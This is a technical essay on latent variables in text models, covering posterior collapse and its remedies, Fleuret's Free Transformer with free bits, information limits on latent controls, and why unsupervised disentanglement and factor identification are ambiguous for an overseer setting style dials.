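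This happened in an experiment on artificial sequences, where the latent variable was a single number. For 500 sequences, the researchers plotted the mean of the exact posterior against the encoder's mean. The exact means spread out while the encoder's stayed at zero, and eventually the exact means returned to zero too.

A model rarely recovers once this has happened. When Razavi and colleagues trained image models without any remedy, the KL divergence dropped to a negligible level after a few thousand training steps and stayed there. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes the same pattern in a network for visual puzzles, where it affects individual parts of the latent code. The paper suggests that once a part's KL is zero, the network gets almost no training signal for learning to use that part again.

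Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, explains more precisely why the collapsed state is stable. In one dimension of $z$, let the prior have standard deviation 1 and the encoder's distribution have standard deviation $\sigma$. The KL term pushes $\sigma$ towards 1 with force $1/\sigma - \sigma$. The reconstruction term resists, but its force fades as $\sigma$ approaches 1, because the decoder then receives mostly noise. If it fades as $2(1-\sigma)^2$, then at $\sigma = 0.9$ the KL force is 0.21 and the resistance is 0.02, about a tenth as strong. At $\sigma = 0.99$ the resistance is only about a hundredth as strong as the KL force. Demisse argues that the resistance fades especially fast in decoders that predict each element from the earlier ones, as language models do. Sampling noise can also make collapse worse, because once it drowns out most of the encoder's signal, losing the rest does little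 further harm.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, found that collapse sets in at a sharp threshold rather than gradually. In their analysis, it occurs when the variance of the decoder's noise exceeds the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most (the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix). They conclude that collapse is not merely a failure of optimisation. Their criterion doesn't apply directly to a language model, which outputs token probabilities and has no noise variance of this kind.

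Wang and colleagues likewise attribute collapse mainly to the model and the data. But He and colleagues avoided collapse by changing only the order of the training updates, keeping the same network, data and objective. Their model predicted text better than the collapsed one, so for those text VAEs, at least, ordinary training had missed a better solution.

### The older remedies and what they cost

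Researchers developed most of the standard remedies between 2015 and 2019 and tested them on small recurrent networks. He et al. compared several on Yahoo answers and Yelp reviews. Losses and KL divergences are in nats per text, and lower losses are better.

| Model | Yahoo cost | Yahoo KL | Yelp cost | Yelp KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
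| KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 358.2 | 4.2 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 360.7 | 11.7 |
| Extra encoder training | 328.2 | 5.6 | 356.9 | 3.4 |
| Extra encoder training and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 355.9 | 3.8 |

KL annealing, which Bowman and colleagues introduced for text, starts training with no weight on the KL term and gradually raises the weight to one. This lets the encoder put information into $z$ before the KL term penalizes it. In their runs, the KL divergence rose quickly, fell sharply once the penalty took effect, and then slowly rose again. On the Yahoo and Yelp datasets, though, models trained with annealing alone still collapsed. Razavi and colleagues tried many schedules on images, and each time the KL divergence vanished as the weight neared one.

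A permanently lower KL weight keeps $z$ in use, but at a weight of 0.2 the VAE predicted text clearly worse than the network without a latent variable. He et al. found that the codes had drifted far from the prior. The decoder therefore trains on codes that a random draw from the prior rarely produces, which is also a problem for an overseer who sets $z$ without the encoder.

He and colleagues' own remedy is to update the encoder repeatedly, usually 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update. They stop the extra updates when the mutual information stops rising, typically within five passes through the data. The method doesn't change the training objective (the ELBO), and combined with annealing it beat the model without a latent variable on both data sets. Training took 2.2 times as long as for an ordinary VAE on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. Ten encoder updates per step were too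 few, leaving a KL divergence of only 1.1 on Yelp.

Word dropout instead weakens the decoder by replacing some of the preceding words with an "unknown" token during training, so the decoder has to get more of its information from $z$. Bowman and colleagues needed both dropout and annealing to avoid collapse. When they hid every earlier word, the KL divergence rose to 15 nats and the VAE's loss was 125, compared with 135 for a network without $z$ that also couldn't see them. But an ordinary network that could see the earlier words had a loss of 100. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to add a latent variable to a large language model and keep its fluency.

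Free bits, which Kingma and colleagues proposed in 2016, exempt a small amount of information from the penalty. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) gives the usual form, in which each dimension $k$ of $z$ has a floor $\lambda$:

$$\sum_{k} \max\big(\mathrm{KL}_k,\ \lambda\big)$$

Once a dimension's KL divergence falls below $\lambda$, reducing it further does not improve the objective, so training does not push the dimension to switch off. Razavi and colleagues found this loss hard to optimise and sensitive to its settings. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes a similar floor, but the parts of the latent code that had collapsed never recovered, possibly because the network learned too slowly.

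Setting a floor on the KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that $z$ carries information about the text. If the encoder gave every text the same distribution, and that distribution differed from the prior, the KL divergence would be positive but $z$ would carry no information about the text. He et al. saw something similar early in annealing, when the KL divergence was large but the mutual information was small.

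Razavi and colleagues restrict the encoder's distributions so that the KL divergence can't fall below a chosen minimum. The simplest way is to fix the encoder's standard deviation at a different value from the prior's. If the encoder's is 0.5 and the prior's is 1, the KL divergence is at least 0.32 nats per dimension. For text, they enforced the minimum by pairing a prior that links each position's latent to the previous one with an encoder that treats the positions independently. Their transformer reached 3.58 nats per token with a KL divergence of 0.17, slightly worse than the 3.55 that the same decoder reached without latents. Even reaching 3.58 required training a second prior to match the latents the encoder produced, because the original prior often generates latents that the decoder rarely received in training.

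A codebook imposes the same kind of restriction. If the encoder always picks a single entry and the prior is uniform, the KL divergence is fixed at the logarithm of the number of entries, which is 7 bits for a codebook of 128. Training can't reduce it, but the decoder may still ignore the entry.

Wang and colleagues instead build a decoder that is injective, meaning that different values of $z$ always give different distributions over texts. They prove that the exact posterior then cannot collapse. They assemble the decoder from gradients of convex functions, which are invertible. On Yahoo, 80 per cent of the latent dimensions were active, compared with none in the ordinary VAE, and the model fitted the text about equally well. The KL divergence was 7.2 nats but the estimated mutual information was only 1.1, so most of the divergence reflected a mismatch with the prior. The number of operations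 needed for training may also grow with the square of the number of parameters, which would be prohibitive for a model with billions of them. The guarantee is also weak, because two distributions can differ too little for anyone to notice.

### Remedies since 2025

In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, Song, Kim and Lee (2025) pursue the same goal without a special decoder. They decode a value of $z$, feed the output back into the encoder, and penalise the distance between the recovered value and the original. If the encoder can recover $z$, different values must have produced different outputs. The share of active dimensions rose from 6 to 86 per cent on images of handwritten characters, and from 13 to 41 per cent on images of clothing. They tested the method only on images. Text is harder because it consists of discrete tokens, and a training signal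 can't pass directly through them.

Demisse's remedy reduces the noise added when sampling $z$ but computes the KL penalty as though the noise were unchanged, so more information reaches the decoder for the same penalty. On images of handwritten digits, the number of collapsed dimensions fell from 16 out of 30 to 1. However, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood. The strongest setting gave the sharpest reconstructions but poor images when $z$ came from the prior, while a milder setting did better than an ordinary VAE on both reconstructions and images generated from the prior. None of these experiments used text.

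The most troubling recent case for an overseer is in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Developers often train a chat model against a reward model, a network that scores responses by how much people would like them. To serve people who disagree, an earlier method infers a latent variable from each user's past choices between pairs of responses, and the reward model uses that variable to score new responses. Kim and Kim found that the variable can collapse, meaning it stops distinguishing between users. The encoder, which infers the variable, separated the two types of user when their preferences were simple ones about pets. On a more varied data set, where some users valued honesty and others helpfulness, it put everyone in the same cluster. The system still accepts a setting for each user, but in effect it applies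 a single reward to all of them and overrides the minority's preferences.

Kim and Kim diagnose collapse by imagining a user who makes the opposite choice every time. In a collapsed 8-billion-parameter model, the encoder gave a user and this opposite the same code, while in a 3-billion-parameter model that hadn't collapsed, the two codes had opposite signs. Kim and Kim therefore train the encoder to mirror the code whenever the choices are reversed, and report less collapse and better predictions of what users prefer. Unlike a KL floor, this partly specifies what information $z$ should carry.

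### The Free Transformer

Fleuret's Free Transformer applies free bits to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch. It is an ordinary transformer that also receives a latent value $z_t$ for every token, halfway through its layers.

1. The tokens pass through the first half of the layers.
2. During training, one extra layer reads the result for the whole text, including later tokens. Its queries come from a single learned vector, the same at every position, to discourage it from simply copying each token.
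3. For every token, this encoder outputs the probabilities of 16 bits. A program samples the bits, which together select one of 65,536 values for $z_t$.
4. A linear map turns that value into a vector. The next layer adds the vector to the input for its keys and values, but not to the input for its queries.
5. The remaining layers predict the next token as usual.

When the model generates text, the program skips the encoder and draws each $z_t$ uniformly at random. If there is a prompt, the encoder supplies $z_t$ for the prompt's tokens. Because the encoder reuses the first half of the decoder's layers and has only one layer of its own, it adds about 3 to 4 per cent to the computation and memory.

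The training loss is the usual prediction loss plus

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\Big(0,\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big) - \kappa\Big)$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of free bits per token. With a uniform prior, each KL divergence is 16 bits minus the entropy of the encoder's choice. At half a free bit, the encoder has to leave at least 15.5 of the 16 bits to chance if it is to avoid a penalty.

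Fleuret first tested what a small model would put into $z$. Each artificial sequence began as 64 underscores. A program wrote a random capital letter eight times in a row at a random position, then gave each character a 1/16 chance of being replaced by an exclamation mark. A two-character prompt named the letter. After training, Fleuret generated groups of sequences that shared the same $z$, so anything they had in common had to come from $z$ or the prompt.

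| Free bits per token | Total for 66 tokens | What $z$ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 1 bit | Little or nothing |
| 1/8 | 8 bits | The position of the letters |
| 1 | 66 bits | The position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 | 528 bits | The whole sequence, and the output was wrong |

The totals agree with the amount of information in the sequences. A run of eight letters can start at 57 places, so its position takes $\log_2 57 \approx 5.8$ bits. The noise makes each character an exclamation mark with probability 1/16, which has an entropy of 0.337 bits per character, or about 22 bits over 64 characters. One bit is too few to encode the position, 8 bits are enough for the position but not the noise, and 66 bits are more than enough for both.

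This doesn't explain the failure at 8 bits per token, because 66 bits were already enough for everything that varied. A likely reason is that the sequences use only 28 different characters, and identifying one takes less than 5 bits. With 8 bits, each $z_t$ can encode its own character, so the decoder learns to read each character from $z_t$ instead of composing a sequence. When the program draws $z$ at random, the letters come out broken and scattered.

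The large models failed in a similar way. With 4 free bits per token, the prediction loss of both the 1.5-billion and the 8-billion model fell sharply during training, and their benchmark scores collapsed. The encoder was passing along the tokens that the decoder was supposed to predict. Fleuret notes that the 8-billion baseline needs about 2.6 bits per token to predict text, which may explain why 2 free bits were safe and 4 were not. $z$ therefore has to carry enough information to be useful, but not so much that it ruins the language model.

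Between a quarter of a bit and 2 bits, training was stable. The prediction loss barely changed with the budget, by around 0.01 nats out of 1.8, as one would expect if information in $z$ roughly breaks even. The benchmarks changed more. These are percentages for ordinary models and for Free Transformers with half a free bit:

| Benchmark | 1.5B model, 47 billion tokens | 8B model, 200 billion tokens | 8B model, 1 trillion tokens |
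|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 5.5 → 7.9 | 15.9 → 18.9 | 26.8 → 29.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 11.2 → 14.8 | 27.8 → 30.6 | 42.8 → 44.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.5 → 2.7 | 8.6 → 9.5 | 32.1 → 33.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.2 → 26.1 | 35.9 → 39.8 | 59.2 → 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.9 → 19.9 | 35.6 → 45.0 | 70.7 → 74.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 44.6 → 46.8 | 52.2 → 48.4 | 56.4 → 56.2 |
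| BoolQ (reading) | 58.3 → 61.4 | 70.5 → 63.2 | 71.3 → 72.5 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 8.1 → 7.3 | 18.1 → 16.7 | 24.8 → 24.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 20.5 → 19.0 | 44.0 → 44.3 | 58.3 → 57.7 |

In the longest run, scores on the seven other benchmarks rose or fell by a point or less. Fleuret used optimiser settings tuned for the ordinary model, which probably lowered the Free Transformer's scores.

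Some of the gains are fragile. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the improvement from 26.8 to 29.9 means five more problems solved, and it shrinks to about one percentage point when Fleuret averages over the last third of training. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens scored 29.2 on CommonsenseQA with a budget of a quarter of a bit, 45.0 with half a bit and 34.6 with one bit, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the budget. The gains on MMLU and CommonsenseQA after a trillion tokens are more convincing because they persist in the averages. The latent variables did no general harm and probably helped somewhat.

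In all these tests the program drew $z$ at random. Fleuret did not examine what $z$ encoded in the large models, or whether a person could usefully choose its value.

### How much information does a control need?

Even a control that the model uses can carry too little information to convey what an overseer wants. Suppose an overseer has 64 equally likely intentions, such as combinations of tone, length and subject, and sets $z$ accordingly. Identifying one of the 64 takes 6 bits. If only 2 bits pass from $z$ to the output, a reader of the output still lacks 4 of the bits needed to identify the intention.

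Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, converts this into an error rate. Let the reader guess the intention, and let $P_e$ be the probability that the guess is wrong. One could supply the missing information by saying whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit, and, if it is wrong, which of the other 63 intentions was meant, which takes less than 6 bits. So

$$4 \le 1 + 6P_e, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad P_e \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

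For $M$ equally likely intentions and $I$ bits of information, the general form is

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

No reader can do better, and most schemes do much worse. If the 2 bits only narrowed the 64 intentions to a group of 16, the reader would be wrong 15 times out of 16.

By this measure, the better remedies provide enough capacity for simple controls. The VAE of He et al. had an estimated mutual information of 3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits, on Yahoo, although their method tends to overestimate it. With 64 possible intentions, a control that carried this much information would have an error rate of at least about 11 per cent. A Free Transformer with half a free bit per token could carry 50 bits in a text of 100 tokens, more than the 6 bits needed to distinguish 64 intentions.

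But Fano's inequality only gives a condition under which a control must fail. In Fleuret's artificial test with one free bit per token, $z$ fixed both the position of the letters and the exclamation marks, and the marks account for about 22 of those 27 bits. The marks were random noise, which no overseer would want to set. A bit about the noise counts as much in the ELBO as a bit about the position, so designers can prevent collapse and still get a control over something nobody chose.

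## Can data alone determine what a latent variable means?

Researchers use the word "identifiable" for two different properties of a latent variable model. In Wang and colleagues' theorem on collapse, a latent variable is identifiable if changing it changes the probability of some text. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the more usual definition, which concerns what the data can determine. Let $\theta$ stand for all of a model's adjustable quantities, and $P_\theta$ for the distribution of data that the model produces. The model is identifiable if

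$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

so that no two different settings produce the same data.

Their example of a model that fails this test is a simulated coin. A program draws $z$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if $z$ is above zero. The result depends entirely on $z$, so $z$ is identifiable in Wang and colleagues' sense. But the probability of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. It is 84 per cent whether both are 1 or both are 5, so no number of tosses will show which pair the program used.

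Some ambiguities are harmless. If a designer trains the one-bit review writer twice, $z = 1$ may produce praise in one copy and criticism in the other, but an overseer can find out which by generating a few reviews. Researchers therefore usually ask only that the data determine the latent variables up to their order, sign and scale, which preventing collapse does not guarantee.

### Independent dials are easy to find

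Many designers have hoped that the right latent variables would stand out because they are independent. If politeness and confidence vary independently across a collection of letters, a model that finds two independent components may have found those two qualities. The usual VAE prior, in which the components of $z$ are independent Gaussians, reflects the same hope.

Statisticians have long known this difficulty from factor analysis, which explains observed quantities as weighted sums of a few hidden factors plus noise. Independent Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the data can't determine which rotation is correct. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) describes this freedom to rotate as the main source of non-identification in factor analysis. With ten factors and ten observed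 quantities, the data also provide only 55 distinct variances and covariances, too few to determine the 100 weights.

If the independent factors in a linear model aren't Gaussian, the data can be enough to identify them. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the horizontal and vertical positions are no longer independent, so the original axes can be distinguished from the rotated ones. Independent component analysis uses this to recover separate signals from several recordings that mix them.

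But a neural network isn't linear, so it can bend the diamond back into a square. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the function that turns factors into data. Their method extends Darmois's 1952 construction, which needs only percentiles.

Suppose the data consist of two measurements of each text, its average word length $x_1$ and its average sentence length $x_2$, and that texts with longer words tend to have longer sentences. Let $z_1$ be the text's percentile for word length. Then compare its sentences only with those of texts that have the same word length:

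$$z_2 = P(\text{sentence length} < x_2 \mid \text{word length} = x_1)$$

At every word length, $z_2$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $z_1$. Together, $z_1$ and $z_2$ determine both measurements. But we could instead start with sentence length and then rank word length among texts with equally long sentences. That gives another independent pair, which fits the data just as well.

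The dials work differently in these two solutions, and we can't tell from the texts which solution is right. Suppose both measurements are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, and an overseer moves the word-length dial from the 50th percentile to the 84th, leaving the other dial at the 50th. In the first solution, words get longer by one standard deviation and sentences by 0.6, because the other dial only sets how long a text's sentences are compared with those of other texts with the same word length. In the second solution, words get longer by 0.8 standard deviations and sentences don't change.

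One can also start with any smooth combination of the two measurements, so there are far more than two solutions. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes another source of solutions. Once the components are uniform and independent, any volume-preserving rearrangement of the unit cube gives new components with the same distribution. According to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), Darmois's construction yields independent components even when the true sources were not independent. A designer who finds independent dials has therefore learned very little about how the texts were produced.

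### The impossibility theorem

By 2019, several variants of the VAE were competing to learn disentangled variables from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such method can work for every possible source of data. Their theorem assumes that there are at least two latent factors, that they are continuous, and that they are independent:

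$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i), \qquad d > 1$$

It concludes that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the latent space to itself with two properties. The transformed variable $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. And almost everywhere

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

which means that each new component depends on every old one. Hyvarinen and Pajunen had already shown that the solutions are not unique. Locatello and colleagues showed how to construct a rival solution that is completely entangled with the original.

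The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables. Call this map $g$.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian, using $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix $A$, such as a rotation, that has no zero entries. The round Gaussian cloud keeps its distribution.
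4. Undo the second step and then the first.

Written as one formula,

$$f(z) = g^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(g(z))\big)\Big)$$

Every step except the third stretches or squeezes each factor separately. By the chain rule, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j$ is therefore $A_{ij}$ times some positive numbers, so it isn't zero. In two dimensions, any rotation works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

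Putting $f^{-1}$ in front of the original decoder gives a rival model. The rival draws $\hat z$ from the same prior, converts it to $z = f^{-1}(\hat z)$, and passes $z$ to the original decoder. Both models then give every text the same probability.

### Politeness and confidence

Suppose a decoder has two latent variables, politeness $p$ and confidence $c$, and that both are independent standard Gaussians. The first two steps of the proof then change nothing, and only the rotation remains. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

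$$u = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{c - p}{\sqrt 2}$$

Since $u^2 + v^2 = p^2 + c^2$, and the density of the Gaussian cloud depends only on this sum, $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians. The rival decoder recovers the original variables from

$$p = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad c = \frac{u + v}{\sqrt 2}$$

Suppose training happened to produce the rival. Its designer reads some texts with a high $u$, notices that they are polite, and labels that dial "politeness". The designer labels the other dial "confidence".

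| Change to the dials | Effect on politeness | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Politeness" up by 1 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| "Confidence" up by 1 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| "Politeness" up by 0.71, "confidence" down by 0.71 | +1 | 0 |

When an overseer asks for a more polite answer to a medical question, the answer also sounds more certain about the diagnosis. The last row shows that the model can still change politeness alone, but only if the overseer knows the angle of rotation.

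More text would not reveal the angle, because the two models give the same probability to any collection of texts. They therefore have the same perplexity and write equally fluently. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues note that this remains true with infinite data. A person could discover the error by moving one dial and grading the results for both qualities, but the texts alone do not contain those grades.

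The effect doesn't require Gaussian factors. If politeness and confidence are scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the full four-step construction gives a similar mixture. Moving the "politeness" dial from 50 to 84, with the other at 50, raises both actual scores from 50 to 76. The mixing can be worse with more factors. For 16 Gaussian factors, there is an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all $+0.25$ or $-0.25$, so moving any dial by one unit moves each of the 16 qualities up or down by a quarter of a unit.

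The theorem requires continuous factors, so it doesn't cover codebooks or the one-bit review writer. But discrete variables can mix in much the same way. Suppose two independent fair bits determine whether a text is polite or rude and whether it is confident or hesitant. We could replace the second bit with one that is 1 when a text is either rude and confident or polite and hesitant. The new bit is also fair and independent of the first, so a decoder that uses it can produce exactly the same texts. Setting it to 1 makes rude texts confident and polite texts hesitant. An overseer who tested it only on rude texts would conclude that it controls confidence.

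### What 12,600 models found

The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but training might still tend to avoid them. Locatello and colleagues tested this on seven image datasets of things like simple shapes, cars and toys. They could score each model because the factors behind the images, such as an object's shape and position, were known.

Locatello and colleagues compared six VAE variants. Two restrict how much information $z$ can carry, and the other four penalise dependence or correlation between its components. They trained each variant on seven data sets, at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. They then scored the resulting 12,600 models on six measures of disentanglement.

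On average, the choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variation in the scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed. Stronger penalties generally made components sampled from the encoder less correlated, which was their immediate aim. But lower correlation didn't reliably produce disentanglement, and this failure is to be expected if independent components are easy to find.

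Some of the models scored well, but choosing them required labels. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities computed without labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL divergence and the ELBO, could be used instead. None consistently tracked the disentanglement scores.

They also chose the variant and penalty strength on one labeled data set and reused them elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of trials in which these settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

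| Where the chosen settings were tested | At least as good as random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different measure | 54.9% |

One random choice would do at least as well as another about half the time, so the last two figures are little better than chance. Even the first figure applies only to the choice of settings, and the designer must still guess which seeds turned out well.

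In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, adding real images of a robotic arm. They reached the same conclusion about choosing models without labels.

These were small image networks, and the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for language models in 2026. But choosing a model is probably harder for text. The experimenters could score their models because they knew which factors had produced each image, and nobody has a list of the factors that produced a collection of letters.

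### Doesn't real data have structure?

The theorem covers every conceivable source of data, including very strange ones, but real texts and real networks are much more limited. Locatello and colleagues agree, and write that suitable assumptions about the model and the data may be enough in practice, because training may naturally settle on the disentangled solution.

That could happen with the standard VAE encoder, because it outputs a separate mean and variance for each component of $z$ and so can't represent errors that are correlated between components. Suppose every text determines politeness to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and confidence to within 0.5. With the original dials, the encoder can represent this exactly. With the dials rotated by 45 degrees, the errors have a correlation of 0.92, and the closest distribution the encoder can output is 0.96 nats from the exact posterior,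 which lowers the ELBO by that amount for every text. Maximizing the ELBO therefore favors the original dials, even though both models give the texts the same probability.

But this preference arises because texts reveal politeness and confidence with different precision, not because of what either one means. If texts revealed both equally well, the errors would be uncorrelated at every angle and the preference would vanish. If texts revealed their sum much better than their difference, training would favour the mixed dials.

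Another approach is to restrict the decoder. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that for two factors the solution is unique up to a rotation if the decoder is a conformal map, which preserves angles, and meets some further conditions. A stronger restriction can easily exclude too much. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a decoder whose matrix of derivatives is orthogonal everywhere must be linear. A useful restriction has to rule out the rival solutions while still allowing a decoder that produces good text.

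*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) assumes that some observed features are "anchors", each of which depends on only one latent factor. In a collection of letters, the word "please" would be an anchor for politeness if its use depended only on how polite the writer was. But its use may also depend on how confident the writer is, and "please stop writing to me" isn't especially polite. The method can identify anchors from correlations if they exist, but someone still has to argue that they do.

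A prior that makes the latent variables independent can even rule out the right answer. Suppose polite writers tend to hedge, so that politeness and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, and suppose the two qualities have equal variance. A model with such a prior can't have both qualities as its dials. It can have their sum and their difference, because these are uncorrelated when the variances are equal, and uncorrelated Gaussians are independent. The prior then leads to the mixed dials from the earlier example instead of the ones the overseer wanted.

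The reply is correct, but its most important implication for an overseer is that, if structure gives a latent variable its meaning, someone has to specify that structure and explain why the texts should have it. The fit to the texts can't be the whole explanation, because a rival model without that structure may fit equally well. Agreement between training runs could show that an architecture consistently favors certain dials, but those could be the wrong ones. Researchers have proved more encouraging results for data that come with extra information, such as labels or the time of each observation.

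Even a theorem that guarantees recovery of the true factors can't guarantee that they are the ones the overseer wants to control. In the rotated model, politeness is a mixture, $(u - v)/\sqrt 2$, and nothing in the mathematics makes $p$ more basic than $u$. If many of the letters come from people whose professional training made them both more polite and more confident, $u$ might be the factor that shaped the texts. A perfect method would then recover $u$, but the overseer would still want to change politeness alone.

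### Factor indeterminacy

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, shows that latent factors can be ambiguous even when the model's parameters are known exactly and enough structure has been justified to rule out every rotation. The problem goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who explained correlations between people's test scores by a single factor of general intelligence, called $g$. Edwin Wilson pointed out in a review of Spearman's 1927 book that many different constructed factors could serve as $g$.

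Peeters analyses the linear model

$$x = \Lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ contains the observed features, $\xi$ the factors, $\Lambda$ the weights and $\varepsilon$ the noise. Take one factor with variance 1, and let $\hat\xi$ be the best estimate of it from the features. If the estimate has a correlation of $\rho$ with the factor, it accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the factor's variance. The features say nothing about the remaining part, $\tau$, which has variance $1 - \rho^2$. One can therefore fill it in either way:

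$$\xi' = \hat\xi + \tau, \qquad \xi'' = \hat\xi - \tau$$

Both versions satisfy all the model's assumptions and fit the same data with the same weights. Because $\hat\xi$ and $\tau$ are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two versions is

$$\rho^2 - (1 - \rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1$$

In factor analysis, the observed variables don't fully determine the scores on a latent factor, so different sets of scores can fit the same model equally well. If the factor has a multiple correlation of $\rho$ with the observed variables, the correlation between two such sets can be as low as $2\rho^2 - 1$. At $\rho = 0.71$, which most researchers would consider a strong correlation, this minimum is about zero. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the model and still mean unrelated things by the factor. Peeters concludes that the parameters don't strictly determine what a factor means.

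Collecting more texts doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the parameters are known exactly. Measuring more features of each text does. Suppose that each feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the factor and that the noise in different features is independent. Peeters's formulas then give:

| Features per text | Correlation of best estimate with factor | Lowest correlation between two valid versions |
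|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

Peeters proves that the ambiguity disappears completely only as the number of features grows to infinity and each factor keeps influencing a fixed share of them with at least some minimum strength. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) similarly defines a weaker, asymptotic form of identifiability, which applies as the number of observed variables grows. A long letter may well contain hundreds of small clues to its writer's politeness, but perhaps only one clue to something the writer mentions once.

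Statisticians have disagreed about how serious this problem is. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, which a posterior distribution describes adequately. Peeters agrees that researchers should report the uncertainty but denies that reporting it solves the problem, partly because the best estimate of a factor varies less than the factor itself.

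When an overseer sets a latent control by typing in a value of $z$, the decoder receives exactly that value, and there is nothing to estimate. But when a program infers $z$ from a small amount of text, very different settings may be compatible with that text. This ambiguity can arise when a BigVAE user encodes passages of their own prose to capture a style, and similarly when a reward model infers a user's values from a few choices.

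In the extreme case, the features carry no information about the factor, so $\rho = 0$ and two valid versions of the factor can be exact opposites. The posterior then equals the prior, which is called posterior collapse. Peeters therefore regards collapse as a modern form of factor indeterminacy, and as a pervasive characteristic of deep generative models rather than a result of training. The mathematical connection is sound for the linear model, but the claim about training is too strong for text VAEs, since He and colleagues prevented collapse in theirs by updating the encoder more often.

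## What extra information gives a latent variable the meaning a person intends?

Most texts come with some record of their origin. A letter has a date, a sender and an addressee, and a review belongs to a category of business. Researchers call such extra observations auxiliary information. The rotated dials that mixed politeness with confidence fit a pile of letters as well as the true dials do, but they may fit worse once someone uses this information to sort the letters into kinds.

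### Contexts that expose a rotation

Suppose politeness and confidence are independent standard Gaussians in private letters. In letters of complaint they are still independent, but politeness has a variance of 4 instead of 1. The rotated dials $u$ and $v$ are no longer independent in the complaints. Their covariance is half the difference between the two variances, $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$, which gives a correlation of −0.6. A model that requires the dials to be independent within each kind of letter therefore rules out this rotation.

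Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built a general theorem and a model, the identifiable VAE, on this idea. They replace the prior $p(z)$ with one that depends on an observed context $a$, such as a class label, a time or the preceding data:

$$p(z \mid a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid a), \qquad p(z_i \mid a) \propto Q_i(z_i)\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(a)\Big)$$

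Each latent variable $z_i$ has $k$ statistics $T_{ij}$, $\lambda_{ij}(a)$ sets how the context acts on them, and $Q_i$ is a factor that doesn't depend on the context. If the context changes both the mean and variance of a Gaussian, $k$ is 2 and the statistics are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$.

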